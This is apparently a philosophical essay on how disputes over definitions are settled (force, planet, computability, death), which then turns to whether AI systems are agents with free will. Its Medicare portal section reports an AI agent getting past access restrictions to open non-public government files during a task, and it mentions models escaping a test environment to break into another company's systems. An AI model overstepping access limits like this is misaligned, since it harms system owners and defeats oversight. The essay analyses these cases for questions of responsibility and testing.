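D'Alembert's book may not have ended the quarrel. Ariga (有賀, 2012), in *活力論争を解消する18世紀の試み*, says historians have established that it did not. Ariga proposes that the dispute began to end when d'Alembert, Pierre Louis Maupertuis and Leonhard Euler rejected the idea that a moving body has a force of its own, which both sides had assumed. Euler, for example, held that force belongs to the relations between bodies. On this account, noticing that both measures were valid would not have been enough to end the dispute.

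Physicists now call mv momentum, when they take direction into account, and half of mv² kinetic energy. They use "force" for the push or pull that changes a body's motion. No physicist today argues over whether momentum or kinetic energy is the real force of a moving body. D'Alembert was right that this part of the quarrel was verbal, but wrong to think the whole quarrel was only words and futile metaphysics.

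### Planet

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto and farther from the Sun. If Pluto was a planet, Eris seemed to be one too, and astronomers were likely to find more such bodies. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), whose work includes naming bodies in space, had never defined "planet". Its members took up the question at their General Assembly in Prague in August 2006.

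Like the astronomers in Balaguer's story about Wilma, they already agreed about how Pluto moved and roughly how large it was. They disagreed about how to classify it, and they did not need to learn more about it to decide. Astronomers who study orbits tend to care about whether a body dominates its region of space. Those who study surfaces and interiors often care more about whether it is massive enough for its gravity to make it round, since round bodies tend to have more interesting geology.

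The IAU (2006) defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its neighbourhood with many other icy bodies, so the IAU classified it as a dwarf planet. That left eight planets, from Mercury to Neptune.

The IAU's rules required only a majority of the members present and voting to pass a resolution, and members voted by raising yellow cards. Individual members had only just regained the right to vote on scientific questions, according to The Space Review, and they had to attend in person to vote. The IAU had almost 10,000 members, but only 424 astronomers took part, Space.com reported in *Pluto Demoted*.

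Members also considered calling the eight planets "classical planets", so that dwarf planets would count as planets too. Only 91 voted for this, and so many voted against it that the IAU did not count them. A resolution that made Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. Another, which would have named the class "plutonian objects", failed by 183 votes to 186. Slightly different attendance could have reversed that result without anyone having to change their beliefs about Pluto.

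Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, complained that fewer than five per cent of the world's astronomers had voted and told Space.com that the definition "stinks, for technical reasons". According to Sky & Telescope's *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, Owen Gingerich, who chaired the IAU's definition committee, thought it ridiculous that a dwarf planet did not count as a planet. That October, the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) told teachers that planetary scientists did not all agree with the resolutions. Some objected to how the IAU had drafted them and conducted the vote.

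Critics have since proposed other definitions. *A Geophysical Planet Definition* (2017), by Kirby Runyon, Stern and others, counts any body that has never undergone nuclear fusion and is massive enough to be round, whatever it orbits. That definition includes Pluto, our Moon and about a hundred other bodies in the solar system. *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets* (2024), by Jean-Luc Margot, Brett Gladman and Tony Yang, keeps the requirement that a planet dominate its orbit, but replaces the vague condition about clearing a neighbourhood with limits on mass. It also extends the definition to bodies orbiting other stars. The lower limit is 10²³ kg, which is about a third of Mercury's mass and about eight times Pluto's.

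No later General Assembly has replaced the official 2006 definition, and most textbooks follow it, but some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet in their research. This causes them little trouble, because a geologist who calls Pluto a planet and an astronomer who calls it a dwarf planet can easily work out what the other means, and both can study it whichever term they use. The New Horizons spacecraft reached Pluto in 2015, as NASA had planned before the vote.

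### Effectively calculable

Mathematicians in the 1930s needed a definition of "method" for a different reason. David Hilbert had asked for a general method of determining whether any given statement in a certain logical language is valid. Someone could show that such a method exists by producing one, which other mathematicians would recognise. But proving that there is none requires first defining what counts as a method.

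Informally, a function is effectively calculable if a person could work out its value in any case by following fixed rules, without insight or luck. Multiplication is an example. Mathematicians largely agreed about examples like this, but had no exact definition that covered every possible method.

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, proposed a definition based on his lambda calculus, a notation in which people calculate by repeatedly substituting one expression into another. When he suggested it to the logician Kurt Gödel in about 1934, Gödel called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel suggested any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that the lambda calculus covered it.

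In lectures that year, Gödel did define a class of functions, using an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. These are the functions whose values we can derive from a set of equations by fixed rules. For example, two equations define addition: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. To find 3 + 2, we apply the second equation twice, getting (3 + 1) + 1 and then ((3 + 0) + 1) + 1. We then use the first equation to replace 3 + 0 with 3, which gives 5. Church and his student Stephen Kleene soon proved that Gödel's definition and Church's define the same functions.

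When Church published his proposal in 1936, Gödel was still not convinced, although one of the two definitions was his own. He later recalled doubting, when he gave the lectures, whether his definition covered every calculation of this kind. Two definitions can agree without capturing the informal notion, because both may leave out the same thing.

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing, working independently in Cambridge, began with a person calculating on squared paper. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and her mind can be in only finitely many states that matter to the calculation. So what she does next depends only on the symbols she is looking at and her current state of mind. Turing described a simple machine that works this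 way and concluded that it could compute anything such a person could calculate.

He then added a sketch of a proof that his machines compute the same functions that Church's notation, the lambda calculus, can define. Such a proof shows how a machine can carry out the substitutions of the lambda calculus, and how expressions in that notation can represent the steps of a machine. Whether two exact definitions agree is a mathematical question, so nobody has to consult usage or hold a vote to answer it.

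Gödel worried about whether any of the formal definitions matched the informal notion of calculability. Turing persuaded him by starting from what a person does when calculating and arguing that the machine leaves nothing out, whereas Church's evidence was mainly that his notation could express every calculable function anyone had thought of. In 1946 Gödel said that this work had given an "absolute" definition, one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal system, and he later credited Turing with making the definition unquestionably adequate. Because the formal definitions had been proved equivalent, Turing's argument also showed that Church had been right.

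Church and Turing both concluded that Hilbert's method does not exist. They could not have reached this conclusion just by stipulating what "effectively calculable" means. If Church had merely decided to use the term for whatever his notation can express, Hilbert could have gone on looking for a method that the notation can't express. Emil Post, who published a model much like Turing's in the same year, criticised Church for presenting it as a definition that his notation can express everything effectively calculable. Post thought this was a hypothesis about the limits of human mathematical powers, which people should go on testing.

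Nearly all mathematicians now accept the hypothesis. László Kalmár argued against it in 1957, but few were persuaded. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a proof of it in 2008 from axioms about what an algorithm is, though a doubter could still question the axioms. Gödel later objected to a further claim he found in Turing, that the human mind can do nothing a machine can't. He suggested that the mind keeps developing, so it might not be limited to finitely many states. But he did not withdraw his view that Turing had correctly defined a mechanical procedure.

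### Death

Before doctors had ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped a few minutes later, so doctors had little reason to ask which event was death. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep the heart beating for days in a patient whose brain had been destroyed.

In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed that doctors declare patients in an irreversible coma dead. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, described tests for identifying them. The patient had to show no response even to pain, no unaided movement or breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helped to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least a day later. They also had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs in someone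 who may recover.

The committee gave two reasons for changing the definition. Keeping these patients on ventilators burdened their families and hospitals that needed the beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Both reasons are practical, and the philosopher Hans Jonas soon objected that the need for organs should not influence where we draw the line between life and death. Jonas could agree with the committee that the patient would never wake up, and even that doctors should switch off the ventilator. But he denied that they should declare the patient dead first, because a surgeon could then use the body as a source of organs while the machine kept it going.

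American states began to change their laws in different ways, so whether someone was legally alive could depend on which state the hospital was in. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which it had developed with lawyers' and doctors' organisations. Under the act, a person is dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must use accepted medical standards to determine this. Most states adopted the act or a similar law.

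The commission argued that without a working brain, the body is no longer an integrated organism, only a collection of organs. The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this in 1998 with cases in which the body survived for months or years after a diagnosis of brain death, in one case for more than fourteen years. Such bodies can heal wounds and fight infections. In 2008, another presidential council conceded much of Shewmon's criticism. The law stayed in place, but most of the council's members defended the brain criterion on new grounds, mainly the loss of consciousness and of the drive to breathe.

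Others would define death differently. Robert Veatch argued that people die when they permanently lose consciousness, even if they can still breathe, and that the law should let people choose between definitions within limits. Some religious groups hold that a person is not dead while their heart is beating. New Jersey law allows for this objection. After doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead in December 2013, her family moved her to New Jersey, where they could reject the diagnosis, and her heart did not stop until 2018.

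Medical practice also departs from the wording of the act. In many patients who pass every standard test for brain death, part of the brain still releases hormones, so they have not strictly lost "all functions of the entire brain". The word "irreversible" raises a similar difficulty. Surgeons sometimes remove organs a few minutes after a donor's heart has stopped. The loss of circulation is permanent by then because nobody is going to try to restart the heart, but it may not be irreversible, because someone might still be able to.

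In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, appointed a committee to revise the act. Its members considered replacing "irreversible" with "permanent" and specifying which brain functions must be lost. They also discussed whether families must consent to testing and whether other states should make exceptions like New Jersey's. Some critics wanted to change the law to fit existing medical practice, while others wanted doctors to test for everything the law required. The commission paused the work in September 2023 because the participants could not agree. The following month, several American medical societies published a guideline under which doctors may declare brain death even if the brain is still releasing hormones.

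Naming the two conditions separately would not have helped much, because a hospital that describes a patient as "brain dead with a beating heart" still has to decide whether a surgeon may take that heart. Under American rules, surgeons must not kill donors by removing their vital organs, so the decision depends on whether the donor is already dead. Whether someone counts as dead also affects inheritance, insurance and murder charges. Some bioethicists would change the rules to allow such donations without calling the donor dead, but that is a moral proposal that many people reject.

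### What each settlement required

The physicists kept both meanings of "force" and gave them separate names. This worked because nothing important depended on which quantity was called "force", and because physicists had stopped believing that a moving body contains a single thing that both sides were trying to measure. The new names did not settle factual questions, such as what happened to the living force of two colliding lumps of clay, so physicists had to answer those by other means.

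Astronomers still disagreed about how to use "planet" when the International Astronomical Union (IAU) decided the matter by vote. A vote can work this way only if people accept the body's right to decide before they know the result, and if those who lose can live with it. The IAU's decision stood partly because dissenters lost so little by it. Its authority over names was enough to change the official list of planets, but not to make geologists find the new category useful.

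Independent definitions of effective calculability turned out to be equivalent, which is the most impressive kind of settlement and probably the hardest to repeat. The definitions had to be exact enough for someone to prove this. People also needed a shared informal notion and an argument, like Turing's, that at least one definition captured it. Astronomers have several fairly exact definitions of "planet", but these pick out different bodies, so no one can prove them equivalent.

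Legislators had to settle on a definition of death because hospitals could not wait. To do this, they needed the power to bind people who disagreed and criteria that doctors could apply reliably at the bedside, but not an agreed account of what death is. Supporters of the 1981 act could vote for the same wording for different reasons, but the people trying to revise it had to say which brain functions matter, and they could not agree.

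## Whether AI systems are agents or have free will

Language models, programs trained to continue text, have made it unclear how to apply the words "agent" and "free will", much as ventilators made it unclear whether some patients counted as dead. Developers connect these models to other software so that the models can search websites, write and run programs, and work on a task for hours, and they call the resulting systems "agents". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system has agency, the capacity to act rather than merely be moved, and whether it has free will. Many of them agree about how the systems work, so at first sight the dispute looks more like the one over Pluto than the one over human free will.

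### Free will as part of the best explanation

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) takes his approach from Dennett. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternative possibilities and control what it then does. If we do, the system has free will in a sense that List calls pragmatic and useful for diagnosis. He does not require it to have some mysterious property, run on an indeterministic algorithm or behave unpredictably.

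A computer's program and current state usually fix what it does next, which raises the question of whether it can meet the condition about alternatives. List had dealt with the same problem for human beings in his book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). Suppose James is at the door of the lecture hall, wants to go home and knows that both Divinity Avenue and Oxford Street lead there. This description fits a huge number of arrangements of the atoms in his body. If determinism is true, some of them lead to his taking Divinity Avenue and others to his taking Oxford Street. So the psychological description leaves both streets open, although his actual arrangement left only one. List thinks that questions about what an agent can do belong to the psychological level. A description of a deterministic program's goals and information also fits many different states of the hardware, so by the same reasoning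 the program could have alternatives.

Van Inwagen would not accept this, because he asks what James was able to do given the whole past and the laws of nature. Applying List's second condition to a machine or a person therefore raises the dispute over "able" again.

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela builds on List's three conditions to argue that agents built on language models have functional free will. An entity has functional free will if we can understand and predict its behaviour only by assuming that it has goals, alternatives and control. Martela distinguishes this from physical free will, which would require an entity's intentions to alter the chain of physical causes. He doesn't claim that these agents have physical free will or that they are conscious.

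His two examples are an imaginary assassin drone and Voyager, a program that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released in 2023. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. It prompts the language model GPT-4 to suggest a task, write code to carry it out, and check whether the code worked. If the code fails, Voyager sends the error back to GPT-4 to try again, and it stores successful code for later use. In a desert, it learns to collect sand and cactus before iron.

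Martela's claim that no other way of explaining such behaviour is viable seems too strong. Voyager's designers can explain a good deal by citing the instructions they gave GPT-4, including one to discover as many different things as possible. But someone predicting what Voyager will do in a desert will do better to ask what it is trying to collect and what it can reach from there. So the weaker claim, that we predict Voyager best by treating it as having goals, is plausible.

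Much simpler programs may pass the test too. The easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win, considers the legal moves and plays the best one it finds. If that is enough for functional free will, chess computers had it decades before language models existed. Martela could accept this, but functional free will would then be much weaker than the control people need to be responsible for what they do. Dennett, whose ideas List and Martela both build on, thought responsibility required more than this. In the 2019 essay *What Can We Do?*, he doubted that a robot's promises could be worth much, because it would be hard to find a penalty that mattered to the robot.

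### Consciousness, bodies and goals of one's own

Some critics would say that a system like Voyager has no intentions. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer following rules for manipulating symbols doesn't understand them, however well it answers questions. For Searle, people are speaking only figuratively when they say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. He later argued that a state must be at least potentially conscious to be a real belief or desire. On this view, Voyager only behaves as if it intended to collect cactus.

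Ordinary speakers may have some sympathy with Searle. In studies of humanoid robots published in 2020, Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall found that people's willingness to say that a robot had free will was connected with whether they thought it could have feelings. The researchers suggest that free will requires things to matter to the agent, and that things can matter only to a being with feelings.

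Part of this disagreement disappears if we use subscripts, as Chalmers recommends. Agency1 is what List and Martela test for, and agency2 is the capacity to act on desires that are, or could be, conscious. Searle can grant that Voyager has agency1, and Martela doesn't claim that it has agency2. They could still disagree about whether Voyager is conscious and whether an unconscious system could be responsible for anything. Chalmers would probably call the disagreement about consciousness a bedrock dispute.

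Other critics argue that an agent needs a living body, or something that works like one. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued in 2024 that language models are not autonomous agents. A bacterium swimming towards sugar has to feed itself to survive, so its own needs set the standard for whether it does well or badly. A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and nothing it writes directly affects whether it survives. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it doesn't generate its own goals. They considered extensions that make language models more like agents, but still preferred to describe ChatGPT as a library that talks.

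The requirement about goals is hard to apply. Voyager uses GPT-4 to pick its own tasks, but the tasks serve an aim its designers gave it, which is to discover new things. Human beings didn't choose their basic drives either. If a goal that came from outside can't be one's own, then James had no goals of his own, and similar reasoning leads Galen Strawson to deny that anybody is ultimately responsible. Barandiaran and Almendros can avoid this by saying that it doesn't matter where hunger came from, because an animal that ignores its hunger will die. This clearly distinguishes animals from Voyager, but whether it distinguishes agents from everything else depends on why we want to draw the line.

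### Does agency depend on an arbitrary choice?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, offer an explanation of why people find it so hard to say which systems are agents. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they adapt four conditions for it from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two co-authors. They argue that, for each condition, an observer has to make a commitment before deciding whether a system meets it. The four commitments together make up a "reference frame".

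| Property | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| Source of action: the system originates what it does | Which variables to include in a causal model | A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy came from the ball and its operator |
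| Normativity: goals regulate what the system does | What makes a goal meaningful | A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill |
| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its behaviour to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but always gives the same response to the same input |

They conclude that nobody can say whether a system is an agent except relative to a frame. This is plausible and fairly modest. But they also call the commitments arbitrary, which would matter much more if it were true. If the choice of frame were arbitrary, two people who disagreed about whether Voyager is an agent could each pick a frame to suit their view, and neither could give the other a reason to change. The same would be true of people who disagreed about James.

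The argument is informal, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, and it supports the word "arbitrary" better for some of the four properties than for others. It shows that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that changing the boundary can change, for example, which strategy is best for the agent. But if we count James's walking stick as part of him, we are still describing an agent, though a slightly different one.

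Both senses of "adaptive" are useful, and we can give them different names. A thermostat responds to the temperature but doesn't learn, and once we have said that, there is nothing left to decide. This part of the puzzle is like William James's squirrel example, and we don't need to call either description arbitrary.

For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on work by Zachary Kenton and others, who count a system as an agent if it would have adapted its behaviour had its actions affected the world differently. They say the answer depends on which variables are in the causal model. But once researchers have chosen the variables, it depends on how the system would behave, which they can investigate by changing the effects of its actions and observing what it does. Some choices of variables are also bad, not just unusual, because they leave out things that make a difference, such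 as the room's temperature in a model of a thermostat.

A system's goals are hard to identify from its behaviour alone. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and researchers sometimes try to work out from a system's behaviour which function it is maximising. A function that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour, because every course of action earns the same total. A preference for simple explanations doesn't fully solve this problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits both a perfectly rational planner with one set of preferences and a perfectly irrational planner with the opposite set, and that the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first.

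Still, some of these descriptions are more informative than others. The zero function fits whatever a system does, so we can't use it to predict anything. William James illustrated the difference in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet, and if we put a card in the way they press against it. Romeo moves towards Juliet, and if someone builds a wall between them he climbs it or goes round. Saying that the filings want to reach the magnet adds nothing to the physics, whereas saying that Romeo wants to reach Juliet lets us predict what he will do about walls he hasn't met yet. A frame on which Romeo has a goal and the filings don't is therefore better than one that treats them alike.

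Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might select frames by predictive or explanatory power, an idea they trace to Dennett, and they leave it to later research to compare this principle with others. If such a principle is defensible, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary. They could reply that we still had to choose the principle, but preferring good predictions to bad ones isn't arbitrary either.

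Whether it helps to treat a system as an agent may depend on who is predicting it. Dennett imagined Martians clever enough to predict everything a stockbroker does by calculating how his particles will move, so they would not need to think of him as wanting to buy shares. Dennett thought they would still miss something real, because the stockbroker could have placed the same order by telephone or in writing, and the Martians wouldn't see what the different movements had in common. If Dennett is right, agency depends on patterns that any observer could find, including one who doesn't need them to make predictions.

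Prediction also can't settle every question about agents. The frame that best predicts a machine's behavior may not be the one we need to decide whether blaming the machine would be fair.

### Profiles, and agents who act for someone else

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want to know what kind of oversight different AI systems need, and a yes or no answer to whether a system is an agent is of little use for that. They compare seven definitions of "agent" from computer science. One, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it, which would include a thermostat. Another, from 2023, requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without the behaviour having been specified in advance. That seems to exclude the thermostat.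 The definitions also differ over whose goals count. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser say an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge says agents act to meet their design objectives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the single question of whether a system is an agent with a profile along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy runs from level 0, where a system can do only what the person in charge of it dictates, to level 5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on the kind of environment. A system with a small effect on a physical environment scores 3 out of 5, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. They use the scheme to compare the Go-playing program AlphaGo, an early version of ChatGPT, a version of Claude that can use other software,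 and Waymo's driverless cars.

Their account explicitly doesn't require mental states like ours. A robot can find its way around a room without human-like beliefs about it. So Searle could accept a system's whole profile and still deny that it intends anything. This is an advantage for someone deciding how closely to supervise the system.

The yes-or-no question of whether an AI system is an agent doesn't disappear completely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent, yet their scale of efficacy starts with an "AI agent" that can only observe. But people choosing safeguards don't need to know whether such a system is an agent, because its efficacy rating of zero already means it can't directly change anything.

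Lawyers use "agent" in another sense, for someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the examples of a lawyer acting for a client and company directors acting for shareholders. The relationship brings duties of loyalty and disclosure, and rules about how far the agent's authority extends. Noam Kolt and other legal scholars think these rules are a useful guide to governing AI systems, but that doesn't make the systems agents in the legal sense. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a computer program can't be an agent or a principal. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

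Something can be an agent in one of the two senses without being an agent in the other. A cat is an agent in the sense that interests biologists, but it doesn't act on anyone's behalf. An estate agent who signs a contract for a client is the client's agent whether or not people have free will.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a website of the Australian government. The main facts are not in dispute:

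- OpenAI was running an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, and had given it the task of researching public spending on medicines. According to ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), the task concerned medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria.
- On 18 June, which was early on 19 June in Australia, the model got past restrictions on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files there.
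- The material included internal file names and general health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and the government also said that personal details did not appear to be affected.
- OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for reports from the public.

ABC Color reports that the model also read credentials, but OpenAI said in an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that it had found no evidence of this.

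The two sides described these events in very different language. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had decided to "scale the fence". OpenAI said "our models took actions we did not intend", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the breach accidental.

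These accounts are compatible. If a dog digs under a fence to reach a neighbour's chickens, the owner may not have intended to harm them, but the dog wasn't digging by accident. Albanese and Marles were talking about what the model did, and OpenAI about what the company had meant it to do.

### What depends on saying that the agent "chose"

Whether the agent chose to open the files depends largely on which of the earlier definitions we use. On List's test it probably did. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. Romeo does the same when he meets a wall, and we can explain this behaviour most easily by supposing that the agent was trying to find the figures. It also had an alternative that it could describe in words, which was to report that the figures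 weren't available. Searle would say that the agent had no real intentions and so chose nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros would add that the goal was OpenAI's and that nothing was at stake for the model.

If we ban the word "chose", as the method of elimination recommends, the people who have to prevent another breach still have questions to answer. One is whether the model would also try to get around a different obstacle. If it was pursuing the figures, closing one way into one portal will do little good, because the model may look for another. If the breach was a malfunction unrelated to the task, closing that way in might be enough. Engineers can test this by giving the model similar tasks in a closed environment and changing the obstacles. They can also test whether an explicit instruction to respect access restrictions would have stopped it. They can do both without settling whether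 the model is conscious.

A profile of the kind Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose would also have been useful here. They distinguish simulated environments, environments that a system can affect only through human intermediaries, and physical environments, where it handles tangible objects. A government web server fits none of these categories exactly, but it resembles a physical environment in that the model could reach the files without a human intermediary. The model's autonomy was high in practice, because for weeks nobody noticed what it had done.

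Few people seem to think the agent deserved blame. Caruso would say it didn't, since he says the same about human beings. Dennett would probably agree in this case, because the model had nothing to lose and had not accepted any rules as a condition of its freedom. OpenAI can retrain a model to make it behave better, or stop using it, without supposing it deserves either.

The word "chose" could matter more in a court. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain between the first person's conduct and the harm. If I leave a ladder in my garden and a burglar uses it to rob my neighbour, the burglar caused the loss. Someone might similarly argue that the model's free choice broke the chain between OpenAI's evaluation and the breach. But the principle is about persons, and the law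 has never treated a program as one. The principle also has exceptions for people whose job is to guard against what others may do, so a prison that leaves its gates open can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that the prisoners chose to leave.

Australian criminal law has the opposite difficulty. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person commits the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend to cause the access and know it is unauthorised. The Code counts companies as persons, but not AI models. If OpenAI is right that it neither intended nor authorised what happened, only the model might have had the required intention, and it can't be charged.

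The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, thinks that AI companies are exploiting this gap. He says they remove the intention that a crime usually requires by calling such behaviour emergent, although it follows foreseeably from how they designed their systems. He concludes that they did intend it. This goes too far, because foreseeing that something may happen isn't the same as intending it. Someone who drives home drunk can foresee a crash without wanting one. Lawyers would call that recklessness, which can also deserve punishment.

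### How Australia assigned responsibility

Two bodies examined the case, but they did not have to decide whether the agent had made a choice in order to hear evidence or review the government's arrangements. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and accepted that OpenAI should have told the government much sooner, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So the company took responsibility for its slow response but still described the breach itself as an accident.

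The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review by its own departments and agencies. On 10 November it accepted and published all 18 of the review's recommendations but not the findings, so there is no public ruling from the review on who was at fault in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese had said in September that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, so some of the fault may lie with the government.

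The government had also asked a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports this and says that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the matter.

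The recommendations concern future cases, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several. One is that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time. Another is that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Albanese also announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

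An offence of this kind would avoid the gap in the Criminal Code, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that either OpenAI or the model intended a breach. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing the model to a gun, which makes no choices, whereas Albanese had described it as something that wouldn't take no for an answer. They belong to the same government and support the same policy, so the policy can't depend on which of them described the model correctly.

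The government still has to decide what counts as a reasonable step, and for that decision it does matter how we explain the model's behaviour. In *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, Edison expects companies and prosecutors to argue over whether an incident came from defective design, poor safeguards or an independent failure of the model. The more a model resembles an agent, the more people seem likely to blame the company, though the company might hope for the opposite. If developers know that their models look for ways round obstacles, they can foresee that a model may get past restrictions nobody asked it to test.

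California's attorney general has already made a similar argument about another case. In July, OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In a lawsuit reported in ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), he calls the incident completely foreseeable and blames OpenAI for testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without adequate supervision.

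## Whether a position on free will can be proven or refuted

Philosophers can settle a question only by giving each other reasons. The Californian case against OpenAI may end in a judgment that the company must obey even if it disagrees, but nobody has that authority over Dennett and Caruso, or over van Inwagen and Lewis. Whether philosophers ever succeed in settling a question depends partly on how much we demand of their reasons.

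### Proof, counterexample, observation and agreement

People who call a question settled may mean that someone has proved the answer, using valid logic and premises that both sides accept. They may mean that someone has refuted one side, either by describing a case that its theory gets wrong or by observing something that the theory rules out. Or they may mean only that the experts agree. A position can do well by one standard and badly by another.

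Van Inwagen has not proved incompatibilism from premises that both sides accept, because compatibilists reject at least one premise of the consequence argument. But the argument still proves something worth knowing, namely what compatibilists must accept about the laws or the past if they say that James was able to take Oxford Street.

A counterexample can also refute one formulation of a position on free will, but most positions have several. The untossed coin refuted the original version of Beta, as van Inwagen accepted. Lehrer's example of a man with a horror of red sweets persuaded many philosophers that Moore's definition of "could" was wrong. In both cases, defenders of the theory revised it and kept their position.

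Researchers could refute Balaguer's hypothesis that torn decisions are undetermined if they learned to predict such decisions reliably enough. Compatibilism is not open to the same kind of test, because compatibilists make no claim about whether determinism is true.

Experts can agree without a proof, as most mathematicians do about effective calculability. They can also agree for good reasons and be wrong. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) gives the example of the luminiferous ether, a medium that the best nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Their evidence was so strong that it would have been unreasonable to disagree with them, but the ether does not exist.

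### Popper on theories that nobody can refute

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued in a 1958 paper that nobody can refute determinism, but said he was convinced it was false. He reasoned that a theory can be both irrefutable and false, because determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable but can't both be true.

Popper calls determinism irrefutable because of its logical form. Kant had said that if we knew enough about a person's mind, body and surroundings, we could predict his actions as surely as an eclipse. According to Popper, this implies that there is a true description of the person's present state from which, given the true laws of nature, his future actions follow. No observation can refute a claim that something exists if the claim puts no limit on where or what it is. Popper's example is the claim that some Latin formula, pronounced in the right way, cures all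 diseases. Nobody can try every formula in every pronunciation, so the claim can't be refuted, although we have good reason not to believe it. Similarly, if psychologists failed to predict that James would take Divinity Avenue, a determinist could say that they had started from an incomplete description of him.

Popper thought we can still discuss such theories rationally, because people propose them to solve problems. We can ask whether a theory solves its problem or merely shifts it, whether a rival solves it better, and whether the theory conflicts with others we need. Kant, for example, believed in determinism about the observable world because he thought it followed from Newton's physics. He also believed that people, as moral beings, are not determined, and he never fully satisfied himself that he had reconciled the two beliefs. Popper says Kant would have given up determinism if someone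 had shown him that it doesn't follow from Newton's physics, even though logic would not have forced him to.

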